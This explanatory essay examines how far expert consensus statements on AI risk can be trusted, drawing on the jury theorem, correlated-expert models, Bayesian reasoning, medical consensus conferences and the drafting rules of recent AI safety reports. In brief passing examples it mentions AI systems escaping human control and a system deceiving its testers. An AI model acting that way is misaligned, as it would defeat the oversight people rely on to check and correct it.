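# How reliable are expert consensus statements on AI risk, and what makes them so?

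## What counts as a consensus statement, and what it means for one to be reliable

An expert consensus statement on AI risk is a text that its publishers present as the shared view of a group of experts on what harm AI could do, how likely that harm is, or what people should do about it. These statements have become more common since 2023. Governments, journalists and campaigners cite them much as they cite climate assessments and medical guidelines, as a quick way to report what specialists know. But the methods for producing them vary widely, and a reader who doesn't know how a statement was produced can easily mistake it for another kind.

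In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and how people might manage the risks. It runs to more than 150 pages, excluding references, and over 100 experts contributed, some of them nominated by governments.

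People cite both as what AI experts agree on. Everyone who signed the 2023 statement agreed to all of it, but working on the 2026 report did not commit anyone to any particular sentence. Under the report's disclaimer, the text need not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. The report has far more content than the statement, which is very short, but far fewer personal endorsements.

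### Five kinds of document

Most of what passes for expert consensus on AI belongs to one of five kinds.

| Kind | Who writes it | Who can change the words | What agreeing commits a person to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | A few people, often at one organisation | Nobody, once signing opens | The exact text, in public and by name |
| Assessment report | An appointed group of experts | The writers and their chair; sometimes governments, for the summary | Anything from broad agreement to nothing at all |
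| Summit declaration | Government negotiators | Any government at the table, before adoption | A political promise by a government; experts promise nothing |
| Delphi study | Organisers write the questions, panel members answer over several rounds | The organisers, with the panel's comments in hand | An anonymous answer, open to revision in the next round |
| Opinion survey | Researchers write the questions | Nobody who answers | One answer, on one day |

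The Center for AI Safety wanted its statement on AI extinction risk to open up discussion and show how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. A signed statement works well for that narrow purpose, but it is a poor way to find out what experts in general think, because nobody can tell from the list of names how many people read the statement and declined to sign, or why. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) does mention one absence, the leaders of Meta. The signatories are also a mix of what the Center called "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and the second group includes Bill Gates and a US congressman.

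Assessment reports vary most in what agreement means. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts established by the United Nations General Assembly in 2025, published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. The panel presented the report as the "broad consensus" of its members and noted that no member need endorse every point. These terms commit members to less than a signature would, but to more than the disclaimer in the *International AI Safety Report* does.

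Whether an assessment report amounts to consensus is disputed. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes gathering and organising evidence from forming a scientific consensus, meaning general agreement among a field's experts that rests on rigorous evidence built up over time. By that standard, the *International AI Safety Report* gathers and organises evidence, but no established process yet forms a consensus. Bommasani, who is also one of the 2026 report's writers, made this argument before the UN panel took shape. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first product of the same process, described consensus on the risks as "still being forged" and in many cases declined to offer confident views. Citing these reports as the consensus of a hundred experts therefore overstates what their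 writers claimed.

Governments and international organisations, not experts, sign summit declarations. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warns of potentially "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. New Zealand joined in October 2024, nearly a year after the others had agreed on the text. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the non-binding New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. People confuse such texts with expert opinion partly because governments invoke science in them. The Bletchley governments committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and the *International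 AI Safety Report* grew out of that summit.

Delphi studies and opinion surveys collect answers rather than endorsements. In a survey, each person answers once, alone, and the researchers publish the spread of answers. In a Delphi study, the panel sees a summary of its answers and then answers again. Participants in either don't have to approve the final write-up, which gives considerable power to the organisers, who choose the questions and the summary. If a survey's organisers report how many people they invited, readers can work out what share responded, which they can't do from a list of signatures alone. Strictly speaking, a survey becomes a consensus statement only when someone summarises the answers in a sentence beginning "most researchers believe".

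### Four questions about reliability

Asking whether a text like this is reliable runs together at least four questions:

1. Are its claims true?
2. Does the text match what the experts behind it believe?
3. Would a second, comparable panel, given the same question, reach the same conclusion?
4. Does the confidence it expresses match the evidence?

Medicine distinguishes between the validity and the reliability of a clinical guideline. *Tools for assessing the content of guidelines are needed* gives definitions of both from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. A guideline is valid if following it leads to the health outcomes and costs that its writers projected. It is reliable, or reproducible, if another set of experts with the same evidence and methods would produce essentially the same statements, and if practitioners interpret those statements consistently. Under these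 definitions, a guideline can be reliable but wrong, because two panels that share a mistaken assumption can reach the same wrong conclusion.

The question about belief, or fidelity, matters because drafting can produce a text that every member tolerates but none would have written. The question about confidence is one of calibration. If a well-calibrated forecaster calls a hundred different events 10 per cent likely, about ten of them will happen. Nobody can do that count for an event that can happen only once, so a reader has to judge whether the stated confidence fits the evidence.

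A statement can be reliable in some of these senses and not others. An imaginary panel of twelve experts considers whether an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid within ten years. Six put the chance at 2 per cent and six at 30 per cent. After a day's discussion they publish "AI could contribute to serious attacks on infrastructure". The sentence is true, and another panel would probably write much the same. But it is a very poor record of what the members think, because it leaves out a fifteenfold disagreement. And because it contains no probability, nobody can ever check whether the panel's confidence was right.

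If the panel publishes the average, 16 per cent, it reports a figure that no member believes. Yet if it did the same for a hundred comparable questions with the same split, and about sixteen of the events happened, its numbers would be well calibrated. A statement can therefore misreport what every member believes and still be the best available guide to what will happen. An exact account of the twelve members' beliefs, on the other hand, is of little use if all of them are badly wrong.

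The 2023 statement does well on fidelity, almost by design, because the Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact and the 22-word text leaves little room for misunderstanding. But two people could sign it and still disagree widely about how likely extinction is, and it gives no probability that could be scored for accuracy. It is also partly a judgement about priorities, which evidence alone can't settle.

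### Three bodies of evidence from outside AI

Consensus statements on AI are too recent to have much of a track record, so most of the evidence on what makes such statements trustworthy comes from other fields.

Medicine has many consensus panels. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began holding consensus development conferences in 1977, and *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes how they worked. A panel reviewed the evidence on a treatment, heard two days of expert testimony in sessions where the audience could comment, and then met in private until every member agreed on a text. Medical groups now use a range of consensus methods, but they often don't explain properly what they did. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* addresses this problem with a checklist for reporting these methods.

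In medicine, later trials with new patients can show whether the panel's advice was good. The most severe AI risks have no comparable test. Doctors can count how often people on a drug have strokes, but there is no past frequency, or base rate, from which to estimate how likely highly capable AI systems are to escape human control permanently. The NIH also chose questions that evidence could resolve. Bengio and colleagues report robust evidence for some AI harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but for risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument.

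Medicine came closest to AI's conditions in the COVID-19 pandemic, when panels had to give advice while the evidence was still arriving. *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging* compares 44 recommendations with reference recommendations on the same questions. Thirty-six (82%) matched the reference in direction, but only 8 (18%) matched in both direction and strength. These figures need some caution because only one recommendation stated its strength explicitly, and the panels may not have worked from the same evidence or by the same methods, as the Institute of Medicine's definition requires. Still, the result is discouraging if we hope that separate panels will quickly agree on how strong their recommendations should be.

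Delphi studies are useful for a different reason. They record how participants' opinions change. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the technique at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. *The Nijmegen Decision Tool for Chronic Low Back Pain* lists its three defining features as anonymous answers, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, and a statistical summary of the group's responses. Anonymity is meant to stop senior or forceful people from swaying the rest. A typical panel has 15 to 30 members and answers three rounds of questionnaires. The organisers decide what counts as consensus. According to *Towards a definition of refractory neuropathic pain for epidemiological research*, some researchers accept agreement among 51 per cent of participants and others want between 60 and 80 per cent, so the same answers can count as consensus in one study but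 not in another.

Many medical panels use Delphi to agree on a definition or a clinical tool, which limits its value as a guide to AI risk. No later event can show that a definition of refractory pain was false. Such studies can show how people come to agree, but they give little help in deciding whether to believe an agreement about an uncertain future.

The third body of evidence comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell) calls it a reference point for the design of international scientific advisory bodies, and proposals for AI panels often refer to it. Governments and organisations nominate its authors, who work in three groups covering the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways of limiting it. They review the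 published research and express uncertainty in a standard vocabulary tied to numerical likelihoods. Unusually, 195 governments then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, as *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes. This summary is the short version that ministers and journalists are most likely to read. Because the scientists' chapters and the approved summary are both public, researchers can compare them to see what the negotiation changed.

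Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, put a full IPCC cycle at five to seven years. AI moves too fast for a cycle that long. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate it grows between threefold and eightfold in a year, so even an annual report is out of date on capabilities soon after it appears. The UN panel has committed to yearly reports, with shorter briefs in between. Speed also has a drawback. The experts behind the UK-led report accepted some research that had not been peer reviewed, because much important AI work is published without peer review.

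Companies hold much of the evidence on AI risk, a difficulty that none of the three comparisons prepares us for. Climate assessments have relied on published papers and government data. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, AI developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Companies also have a stake in how the risks are assessed. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that political pressure from governments had made the IPCC vulnerable to conservative estimates of climate risk. The paper warns that an equivalent body for AI would face similar pressures because developers have strong incentives to present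 their systems' risks conservatively.

Reproducing a panel's conclusion therefore doesn't by itself show that the conclusion is reliable. A second panel on AI risk might agree with the first because the evidence supports the conclusion, or because both panels read the same company disclosures and neither could see what the companies had left out.

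## When agreement among experts is evidence that they are right

Inferring that experts are right from the fact that they agree requires four premises. The experts must do better than chance on questions of this kind (competence). They must form their judgements without copying one another or relying on a common source (independence). They must report what they believe (sincerity). And they must be people who would probably have reached a different view if the facts had been different (sensitivity). People who cite a consensus seldom state any of these premises, and the inference can fail if even one is false. For example, if a thousand honest and able people all trust the same faulty instrument, their agreement is no better evidence than one person's judgement.

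### Majorities and the jury theorem

The mathematical case for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 worked out when a majority of jurors is more likely to be right than any one of them. Suppose an odd number of jurors (to avoid ties) vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each juror picks the correct answer with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is correct rises toward 1 as more jurors join.

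Suppose there are 11 judges and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right when six or more of them are, which happens about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98 per cent. But if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding judges makes the majority less reliable. A majority of 11 is then right about 25 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2 per cent.

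Adding more people makes a group's judgment more reliable only if the group is already competent, and general expertise doesn't guarantee competence on the question at hand. People who judge most cases well can still be wrong more often than right on the confusing ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the example of trials in which a lying witness seems honest. High overall accuracy isn't enough either. If a disaster strikes in one year out of a hundred, someone who predicts "not this year" every January is right 99 per cent of the time but gives no information about when the disaster will happen. Some later versions of the jury theorem therefore require judges to be right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent.

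Independence is hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops jurors from swaying each other's votes, but they have all heard the same witnesses. Shared evidence, concepts and methods make people right or wrong together. One way to keep the theorem is to require only that judges be independent given their shared evidence. Perhaps they are, but if that evidence is misleading, most of them will be wrong. Dietrich (2008) concluded that no single notion of probability justifies assuming both that judges are competent and that they are independent.

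A weaker theorem still holds when experts share evidence. As the group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the evidence points the wrong way one time in five and the right way otherwise, a million experts will still be wrong one time in five.

### What a hundred correlated experts are worth

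How much does dependence cost? Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries the information of a smaller number of independent ones, and that this number tends to be remarkably low. In the simplest case, n experts make numerical estimates, all are equally accurate, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation r. The equivalent number of independent experts is then

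n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A hundred experts with a correlation of 0.2 come to 100 / 20.8, or about five.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If experts' errors have an average correlation of r, then adding more experts never provides more evidence than 1/r independent experts would. The hundred or so contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* might be equivalent to seventeen independent experts, or five, or two, and we can't tell which from the number of contributors alone.

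Experts' forecasts can be highly correlated in practice. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly page sales from the same five pieces of information, with an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Some of this correlation can come from accuracy, just as two good thermometers agree because both are right. The formula's penalty applies only to shared error, so a correlation between forecasts can make a group look more redundant than it is.

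Broomell and Budescu also modelled why experts' judgments correlate. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of the available cues (test results, past sales and so on) and adds some random error. How strongly the cues correlated with each other mattered most. Random error lowers the correlation between experts, so a panel whose members disagree a lot may be independent or merely careless. They also cite Robin Hogarth's result that a newcomer who lowers the group's average correlation can add more to a panel than the expert with the best individual record.

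Even when experts' errors are correlated, the average of their estimates is, on average, no worse than the estimate of one expert picked at random, because the squared error of a simple average is never greater than the average squared error of the people in it. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) uses a similar standard, counting a crowd as wise if it beats a randomly picked member. But a crowd can meet that standard and still be badly wrong.

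### Would they have written it anyway?

Agreement among experts is evidence that they are right only if they are independent and could have reached a different conclusion. According to Boaz Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman holds that one person's agreement with another adds weight only if it was more likely to occur if the claim were true than if it were false. The agreement of a guru's followers doesn't meet this condition, because they would agree with the guru either way.

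The same test works for a published text. How probable was this text if its claim is true, and how probable if it is false? The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and by Bayes' theorem

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

Suppose two panels each publish the sentence "AI agents now on sale can break into a hospital's network without human help". A reader initially thinks this is 20 per cent likely, or odds of 1 to 4.

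Everyone on the Alarm Panel went into the field because they feared this outcome, and all of them have watched the same company demonstration. They would publish the sentence with probability 90 per cent if it were true and 60 per cent if it were false. Publication is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the sentence is true, so a reader who gave it a 20 per cent probability beforehand should raise that to about 27 per cent.

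The Testing Panel includes hospital security staff, ran its own attacks, and has twice reported that earlier systems failed. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would publish if the claim were true and a 6 per cent chance if it were false. Publication is therefore 10 times as likely if the claim is true, and should raise the reader's confidence in the claim to about 71 per cent.

The Alarm Panel is the more likely of the two to warn of a real danger, but its warning is much weaker evidence that the danger is real. Its silence would be stronger evidence that the danger is not real. If it investigated and declined to publish, the reader's estimate of the probability of danger should fall from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent.

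Nobody can measure these probabilities exactly for a real panel, but readers can estimate them roughly by asking whether the group has ever published the opposite conclusion and what finding would have stopped it from publishing this one. The wording also matters. The imaginary power-grid panel could have published its sentence, that AI "could contribute to serious attacks on infrastructure", almost regardless of the facts, so the ratio for any particular danger is close to 1, however eminent the panel's members are.

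Expert agreement is harder to assess when the claim is about the future, because experts can't observe the event and can respond only to present facts that bear on it. When a forecast rests mostly on theoretical argument, the value of agreement depends on whether the field catches bad arguments. Mathematicians' agreement on a proof is good evidence because other mathematicians usually find any flaw. In a small, young field with few critics, agreement adds little to the argument itself, and readers do better to study the argument. Similarly, according to a passage quoted by the blog Vridar (2025), a handful of specialists on an esoteric topic may well have knowledge, but their consensus can't serve as an indicator of it.

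### What philosophers ask of a consensus

Miller argues that we should trust a consensus when the experts' knowledge is the best explanation for it, which means ruling out three other explanations. The experts may have reached the right answer by luck. Misleading evidence or a shared bias may have led them all to the same mistake. Or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth.

Even eminent experts sometimes claim to agree when they don't. In the 1950s, the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel of geneticists how much radiation people could safely receive. Drawing on the historian John Beatty, Jacob Stegenga reports in *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences* (2014) that their estimates of the danger differed by more than a factor of a thousand. Yet the published report claimed "no disagreement as to fundamental conclusions". The geneticists worried that if they looked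 divided, physicists would take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

To rule out the bad explanations, Miller sets three conditions, each a matter of degree:

- *Social calibration*: the experts mean the same thing by their terms and share standards of evidence.
- *Apparent consilience*: different kinds of evidence seem to point the same way, and nobody has ignored or suppressed evidence that points elsewhere.
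- *Social diversity*: the people who agree differ in background, employer, funding and outlook.

The diversity condition is the contested one. Miller defends it by asking us to imagine that studies of several kinds all find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and that we then learn tobacco companies paid for every one. The evidence still looks consistent, but we have lost our reason to trust it. Stegenga thinks diversity matters mainly because it helps get all the evidence considered, and that too much of it can prevent any conclusion. He has a point about committees, but Miller's condition seems right as a check for readers of a finished text, since an outsider can find out who paid for a study far more easily than whether its methods were sound.

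Even a diverse group of experts can agree on something false, because different biases can push towards the same falsehood. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Miller finds that several separate factors supported this mistake: a prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than from one course of antibiotics.

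Miriam Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, goes further and denies that consensus has any special connection with truth, since science has often progressed without it. She is also sceptical of consensus conferences like those of the NIH, because a conference can't properly settle a question before the evidence is clear and isn't needed afterwards. Her examples include a 1994 conference on ulcers, which met after researchers had already accepted that a bacterium causes them.

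Stegenga reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He wants a conference to consider all the available evidence, weigh its various qualities, and narrow the range of opinion. Conferences do the first two well but the third badly. In 2006 Canada's public health agency brought together virologists, physicians and occupational health experts to decide whether influenza spreads mainly by touch or through the air. They examined the evidence but didn't agree. According to Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply that conferences can answer questions on the border of science and policy that ordinary research never takes up. Most AI risk statements address such questions, so the reply has some force here, though it defends the statements' usefulness more than their accuracy.

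The historian Naomi Oreskes, the best-known defender of scientific consensus, led an analysis of 928 papers on global climate change from 1993 to 2003. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Do We Ignore the Dire Warnings of Scientists?* (2019), none disagreed that humans are causing warming. She also defends the consensus by arguing that the theory behind it has inductive support, successful predictions, converging evidence of different types, and explanatory power, and that it has survived attempts to refute it. Miller objects that the consensus then adds no reason to trust the theory, because a minority theory with those qualities would deserve just as much trust. The logic is correct, but most readers can't check the qualities for themselves, so agreement among people who can is useful, if second-hand, evidence.

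Policy may not need consensus. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that demanding a united front before acting misrepresents science, can silence legitimate dissent and sets a standard that science often can't meet. This matters for AI because the stakes are so uneven that a government can reasonably pay for precautions against a disaster most experts think unlikely. It then needs to know how the experts' estimates are spread, which a consensus text tends to obscure.

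### Who is an expert on AI risk?

Questions about AI risk span several professions, and an expert in one may not be competent to judge the parts that belong to the others. One example is the claim that AI will help a small group cause a pandemic. A machine learning researcher can judge what a model can explain, a virologist can judge how much of the difficulty lies in laboratory skill, and a security analyst knows more about whether anyone with the motive would try. If a hundred machine learning researchers endorse the whole claim, they have expertise only in what the model can explain and are taking the rest on trust.

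Scientists normally trust each other's results. Beatty argues that a consensus may show only that trust, so its worth depends on whether the trust is justified. The danger in AI is that the trust is circular. Biologists might be worried because of what AI researchers tell them about the models, while AI researchers are worried because of what biologists tell them about pathogens.

There is no neutral way to decide who counts as an expert on AI risk. The people who build AI systems know the technology, but building it gives them no special practice in forecasting its effects on society. Those who study AI risk full time know the arguments, but many chose the work because they already found the arguments convincing. Surveys of the two groups could give different answers even if both surveys used sound methods. Oreskes's approach of counting papers would have the same problem, since people who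 think a risk is negligible seldom write papers about it.

Experts who chose their field because they were already worried about AI aren't necessarily biased, since good evidence may be what worried them and led them to change careers. Selection also affects who develops AI, because people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build are less likely to take jobs building it. The most informative experts are those whose views moved away from where they started. Hinton and Bengio made their names developing neural networks, so their later warnings can't be explained by their having entered the field out of fear.

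### Shared evidence and opposed interests

The premise that experts judge independently is probably the weakest one for AI. Experts in different countries and institutions read the same benchmark scores (results on standard tests used to compare systems) and the same company safety reports. If a test's answers were in an AI system's training data, everyone who relies on that test overrates the system. Broomell and Budescu's model predicts a high correlation between experts' judgments in this situation, and adding more experts who read the same documents does little to reduce it.

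Company secrecy also makes expert agreement less sensitive to the facts. If a developer withholds results showing that its newest system deceives its testers, outside experts will write the same report they would have written if those results didn't exist.

The speed of the field may also make agreement among AI experts weaker evidence. In a computer model by Kevin Zollman, which Miller describes, a scientific community tends to find the truth if its members hold strong views or if they communicate fast, but not if they do both. People with weaker convictions give way too early, and if they were right, the community never finds out. Many AI researchers hold strong views, and news of results spreads within hours. Real researchers are more complicated than simulated ones, but the model gives a reason to value groups that reach their own conclusions before reading everyone else's.

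Agreement among experts is weaker evidence that they are right when they use the same term for different things. For example, two experts may agree that "artificial general intelligence" poses serious risks when one means software that can do most office work and the other means a system that outperforms all of humanity.

Financial interests may also influence what experts say about risk. Many of the people with the best access to advanced systems work for the companies that sell them, and some safety organisations depend on donors who give because they fear AI. Critics of risk statements point to one set of interests or the other. A natural reply is that developers have reason to play down dangers that could bring regulation, while safety groups have reason to play them up, so a claim that both accept is less likely to be a product of either group's interests.

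Agreement between AI companies and safety groups is stronger evidence when their interests conflict on the question. Their interests often conflict over whether a government should restrict a product. But both may benefit from the claim that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful, because it helps companies attract investors and safety groups attract donors. As in the ulcer case, separate motives may then support the same belief, so agreement between the two camps about future capabilities is weaker evidence than it seems.

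Statements deserve more weight when they go against the interests of whoever makes them, because an organization is unlikely to publish a false claim that hurts it. Examples include a developer reporting that its own system helped testers plan an attack, and a safety group reporting that an ability it had warned about failed to appear.

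## Who chooses the experts and who holds the pen

People with a stake in a statement can influence it without falsifying anything, by choosing the question, picking the authors, writing the first draft or settling the final wording. Drafting power means control over any of these steps.

Suppose a health ministry wants advice on AI agents and hospital networks. If its officials ask "How could AI agents help attackers?", even a panel of sceptics will list dangers. If they ask "Have AI agents made hospitals easier or harder to attack?", the same panel could give a reassuring answer, since defenders use AI agents too. Whoever picks the authors decides whether the panel includes anyone who has run a hospital's security. Whoever writes the first draft largely decides what the others will argue about, because it is easier to correct a paragraph than to notice that one is missing. When the panel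 is split, whoever rules on the wording can choose between "may" and "probably will". Readers see the wording, but they can seldom tell from it how the question, the choice of authors and the first draft shaped the result.

### The NIH conferences

The NIH tried to assign these steps to different people in its consensus conferences. It had issued more than 120 statements by 2004, and the latest conference listed in its *Previous Conference Statements* took place in March 2013. Baratz's *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program* describes the procedure as it stood in the late 1980s.

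Preparation usually took 12 to 15 months. Once the NIH had chosen a topic, a planning committee of its staff, outside researchers and the panel's future chair wrote four to six questions, drew up the programme, and recommended speakers and panel members. Staff searched the medical literature to check that no panel member had published a position on the topic. NIH rules from 2008 also excluded anyone with a financial or career interest in the topic, along with employees of the NIH's parent department. Panels had 9 to 16 unpaid members. Some were researchers or practising doctors, and others were statisticians, lawyers, ethicists or patients.

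Several months before the public hearings, the chair gave each question to a small group of panel members, who outlined what an answer would need to cover. At the hearings, experts spoke for 15 to 30 minutes each to audiences of 200 to 1,100 people. The panel wrote in private from the second afternoon, sometimes into the early hours, with NIH staff there to check statistics and enforce the programme's rules on content. The next morning the chair read the draft aloud to the audience. The panel then revised it, and everyone met the press that afternoon.

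The panel wrote the statement itself. The organisers twice brought in a science writer to help, and both times the panel refused outside editing. But under the 2008 rules, NIH communications staff wrote the press release, and the panel had 10 to 15 minutes to review it. Many journalists would have read the press release first, and some may not have read the statement at all.

NIH staff had more influence over the questions. Baratz reports that two evaluators, Wortman and Vinokur, examined 84 questions from 12 sets that planning committees wrote for conferences between 1980 and 1982. They concluded that the questions tended to reflect NIH staff's concerns, and only five dealt with economic, legal or ethical matters. For a conference on Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous childhood illness, the planners dropped a question about whether aspirin was linked to the disease because it couldn't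 yet be answered scientifically. The audience and some panel members objected, so the panel added a short passage on aspirin. Within a year, another government agency issued a fairly definitive statement on the link.

A 1983 conference on liver transplants shows how an issue can influence a consensus statement even when it is barely discussed. NIH staff had concluded in 1980 that the operation was largely experimental, but press coverage of sick children and pressure from Congress led the NIH to hold a conference anyway. Insurers were unlikely to pay for the operation if the panel called it experimental. Two critics, Markle and Chubin, argued that insurance coverage was the pivotal issue, that the conference barely discussed it, and that it influenced the statement in ways the participants didn't admit.

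Critics also attacked the overnight writing. The Institute of Medicine's *Consensus Development at the NIH* collects complaints that the "grueling night sessions" led to hurried conclusions and that a vocal few had dominated some proceedings. In 1984 a panel advised all Americans aged two and over to eat less fat and cholesterol. Ahrens objected that the panel had stretched the evidence, because the main clinical trial had tested a drug, and only in men at high risk of heart disease. Oliver blamed the shortage of time and a panel already biased against cholesterol. He suggested giving a small group two years to review the literature instead. In a slower version run by one NIH institute, the panel had 12 to 18 months before the conference to draft a report and circulate it for comment.

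The NIH also changed how it chose panel members. It first tried "balanced" panels, with equal numbers of advocates on each side, but their discussions tended to turn into unproductive debate. It then moved to "neutral" panels of people with no published view, though such people may still have opinions. The neutral panels reached agreement more easily, but some critics thought the panels favoured existing practice, and one evaluation found that panel members and speakers were often acquaintances of NIH staff. On AI risk, the neutral rule would exclude Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as their best-known critics.

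### How the choice of members changes the answer

British researchers tested the effect of panel composition. They asked groups of clinicians to rate antidepressants and three kinds of psychological therapy as treatments for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. Sixteen groups met in person. Half of these contained only general practitioners (GPs), and half mixed GPs with mental health professionals. Half the groups received a review of the research. The researchers also varied whether members should assume realistic or ideal health service resources. Members rated the treatments privately, discussed them as a group, and then rated them privately again.

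The groups' conclusions agreed with the research evidence in only 51 per cent of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely when a group had the literature review, when the evidence fitted what clinicians already believed, and when the group contained only GPs. The last result suggests that a more varied panel is not always more accurate. The assumption about resources made no difference.

*An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) looked at the individual ratings from these groups and from four more that worked by post, 346 people in all. Profession made the largest difference to ratings, and age and sex had smaller effects. On a nine-point scale, GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, and antidepressants slightly higher. Fewer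 than one in ten of the invited clinicians took part, so the volunteers may not be typical of their professions.

Other research supports this. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, found 22 studies that compared individuals within groups and 30 that compared groups. Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than other doctors do. People whose work is subject to a set of performance criteria are more critical of those criteria than outsiders are. The review found little general evidence that members' characteristics other than specialty mattered, and differences between countries followed no clear pattern. Hutchings and Raine recommend panels with several specialties because such panels can consider more views, which is a weaker claim than saying they are more often right.

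If the same holds for AI, engineers who build a system will probably rate it more favorably than those who don't, and company staff will be more critical than outsiders of standards that bind their employers. A panel that balances its members by country but draws most of them from one profession may have balanced the wrong characteristic. But nationality could matter more on an AI panel than it did on these medical ones, because advanced AI is a matter of national rivalry, unlike irritable bowel syndrome.

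Financial interests are common on medical panels. Between 2000 and 2010, national organisations in the United States and Canada published 14 guidelines on screening or treatment for diabetes or high cholesterol. Of the 288 people on the panels that wrote them, 138 (48 per cent) reported a conflict of interest. Five of the guidelines had no declarations, so the true share may be higher. These figures don't measure how often a conflict changed a recommendation. A strict rule such as the NIH's ban on financial interests would have excluded nearly half of these panel members.

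### How three AI reports divide the work

The Chair of the *International AI Safety Report* holds most of the drafting power. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out procedures that give the Chair the final say on the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including its wording. Governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members comment on drafts and can ask for a note of their differing views, but the Chair decides what to do when they disagree. The procedures include no method for choosing or replacing the Chair. Pouget and colleagues point out that the UK government set these rules on its own.

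The 2024 rules covered only the two versions of the first report. Bengio and colleagues describe a more collective arrangement for the 2026 edition, in which a writing team of over 30 people, led by Bengio as Chair, "jointly had full discretion". The government nominees gave only technical feedback. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also sent reviewers, and the writers decided which comments to accept.

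Giving one editor this much power speeds up the work and stops governments from blocking sentences they dislike. Bengio has also appointed people who disagree with him. The senior advisers include Hinton, who shares many of his fears, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting predictions of AI catastrophe. But advisers have no vote on the text, and the questions a report covers can matter more than who advises on it. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. After what Bengio calls extensive consultation, the 2026 edition dropped these to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. A footnote explains the change, but a reader who compares only the contents pages could conclude that experts had stopped worrying about bias.

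Governments had more say over who sits on the UN panel. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call in late 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 names for the 40 seats, so the General Assembly could do little except accept or reject the list. It accepted the list in February 2026. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* gives the vote as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine, which abstained, was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

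In March 2026, the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. No more than two members share a nationality, and 19 of the 40 are women. The members are less evenly spread across employers. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company.

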